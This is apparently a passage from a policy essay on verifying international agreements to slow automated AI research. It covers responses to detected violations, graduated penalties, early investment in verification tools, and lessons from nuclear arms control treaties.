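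Growth in task length is only a rough proxy for the advantage a cheater gains. The 2.8-fold figure assumes the compliant developers make no progress. If they continued at half the normal pace, the cheater's relative gain after six months would be 1.7-fold. The trend also reflects the whole industry's growing compute and shared ideas. A secret project with a fraction of the chips would probably fall behind it, but a model that speeds up research could help the cheater exceed it. Tasks that are 2.8 times as long also don't translate into 2.8 times the revenue or military power. The gain might matter very little, or it might turn a model that needs supervision into one that can run a research project.

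The IAEA bases its detection goals on the time needed to make a weapon. In AI, the equivalent deadline is often the end of a training run. Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning." He wants monitoring during training and a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity.

### What has to follow detection

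Fred Iklé, an American strategist, titled a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection – What?* Governments still don't have a good answer. In a working paper for Deep Cuts, an arms control project, Edward Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

Russia's banned cruise missile shows how slow the response to a violation can be. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the United States became aware of the violation after 2010. It was still reviewing its options in 2017, three years after accusing Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes some of the options, such as developing new US missiles or suspending other arms control agreements. Several analysts thought suspending those agreements would harm US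 security by removing all limits on Russia's nuclear forces. The United States withdrew from the treaty five years after the accusation, and in that time something that doubles every four months would double fifteen times.

To respond faster, AI developers or governments would have to agree before any dispute on what evidence counts and who interprets it. When John F. Kennedy saw the first photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, he had to rely on experts to tell him what they showed. A president reading a data center's job logs would need the same help. Experts can also come under pressure. SIPRI cites accounts of Henry Kissinger pushing intelligence analysts for numbers that would help him in the SALT talks. A joint technical panel, appointed in advance, would be harder for one government to influence.

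Someone also has to decide whether a party has broken the agreement. New START gave the United States and Russia a commission for raising compliance concerns, but each government judged the other's compliance for itself. Companies in one country could accept a ruling by an arbitrator or a court. States are unlikely to give up that much control, but they might let a panel establish the facts, such as how many undeclared chip-hours a company used, and then decide for themselves how to respond. The panel would also have to distinguish technical slips, such as a late or incomplete declaration, from what treaty law calls material breaches, which are violations that undermine the agreement's purpose.

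Finally, the parties must be willing to carry out the response. Going back to an all-out race is a poor punishment for a small violation, and a party that fears the race may not go through with it. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of market access. The parties could also reduce the violator's compute. A company that exceeded its research allowance by 2 million chip-days might lose 4 million from later quarters. This would offset some of the gain, as Nitze's test requires, but only if the company stayed in the agreement. Even then, it would still have whatever model it had trained.

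### Building the tools before deciding

Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend building verification tools now without yet committing to slow down, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by the Institute for Progress in August 2026. They think AI companies are making real progress toward automating their research, but they are much less sure how much that will accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be. They want the government to work out risk thresholds in advance. If AI research crossed one, companies would have incentives to move staff and compute from the riskiest work to safety research, defenses against misuse, and products for customers.

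Their best argument for starting early is that better verification tools would allow narrower agreements. Governments that wanted a reliable international deal today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centers, so pacing would amount to a pause. With better tools, they could restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone. But by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

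Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would help lead it. The consortium would provide test clusters, an ideal one of which might cost tens of millions of dollars, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. It would also run a contest in which teams receive small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that others had broken them. Measurements from the contest could begin to replace invented figures like the 90% and 5% above.

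The main historical alternative is to agree first and work out the checks later. In 1946, the United States wanted a system of control in place before it gave up its nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons before discussing control. A Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, later compared the American approach to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. The Soviet position has some merit, because two governments that have already accepted a limit have a reason to find a workable way of checking it, whereas governments that haven't can argue about methods forever. Some may prefer to keep arguing. SIPRI cites an analysis which found that many Reagan officials who called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable actually opposed any ban.

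But agreeing first can just postpone the argument over verification. In 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a statement of principles for complete disarmament, and immediately disagreed about what it allowed them to check. The United States wanted to verify the forces each side kept as well as the ones it destroyed, but the Soviet Union would accept inspection only of the disarmament itself. An AI agreement could break down the same way if one government let inspectors confirm that it had stopped a training run but not see what it used the chips for next.

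The Soviet Union also regarded inspection without disarmament as spying. China could say the same about the Institute for Progress's recommendations, which include more US intelligence collection on Chinese AI companies and tighter controls on chip exports. Test clusters and contests in the United States would avoid this problem because they require no access to China. Joint tests would be more sensitive but would do more to produce tools that both governments trust.

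Governments might also misuse verification tools. Equipment that shows whether a company stayed under a compute cap could help enforce a badly designed cap, or one that protects large companies from new competitors. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a companion post, Fist and Khan say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially since governments might regulate counterproductively. They therefore favor measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, are worthwhile even if automated research proves harmless, and don't create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

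They also argue that waiting could lead to worse rules. After a serious accident, a government without precise tools might turn to something like a broad ban on new data centers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the recommendations would give countries "more moves they can make on the gameboard." Some of those moves could be bad, and a promise by today's government not to make them wouldn't bind the next. The risk is smaller for tools that report only whether a company complied, and for data that an independent body holds and must delete after a fixed period.
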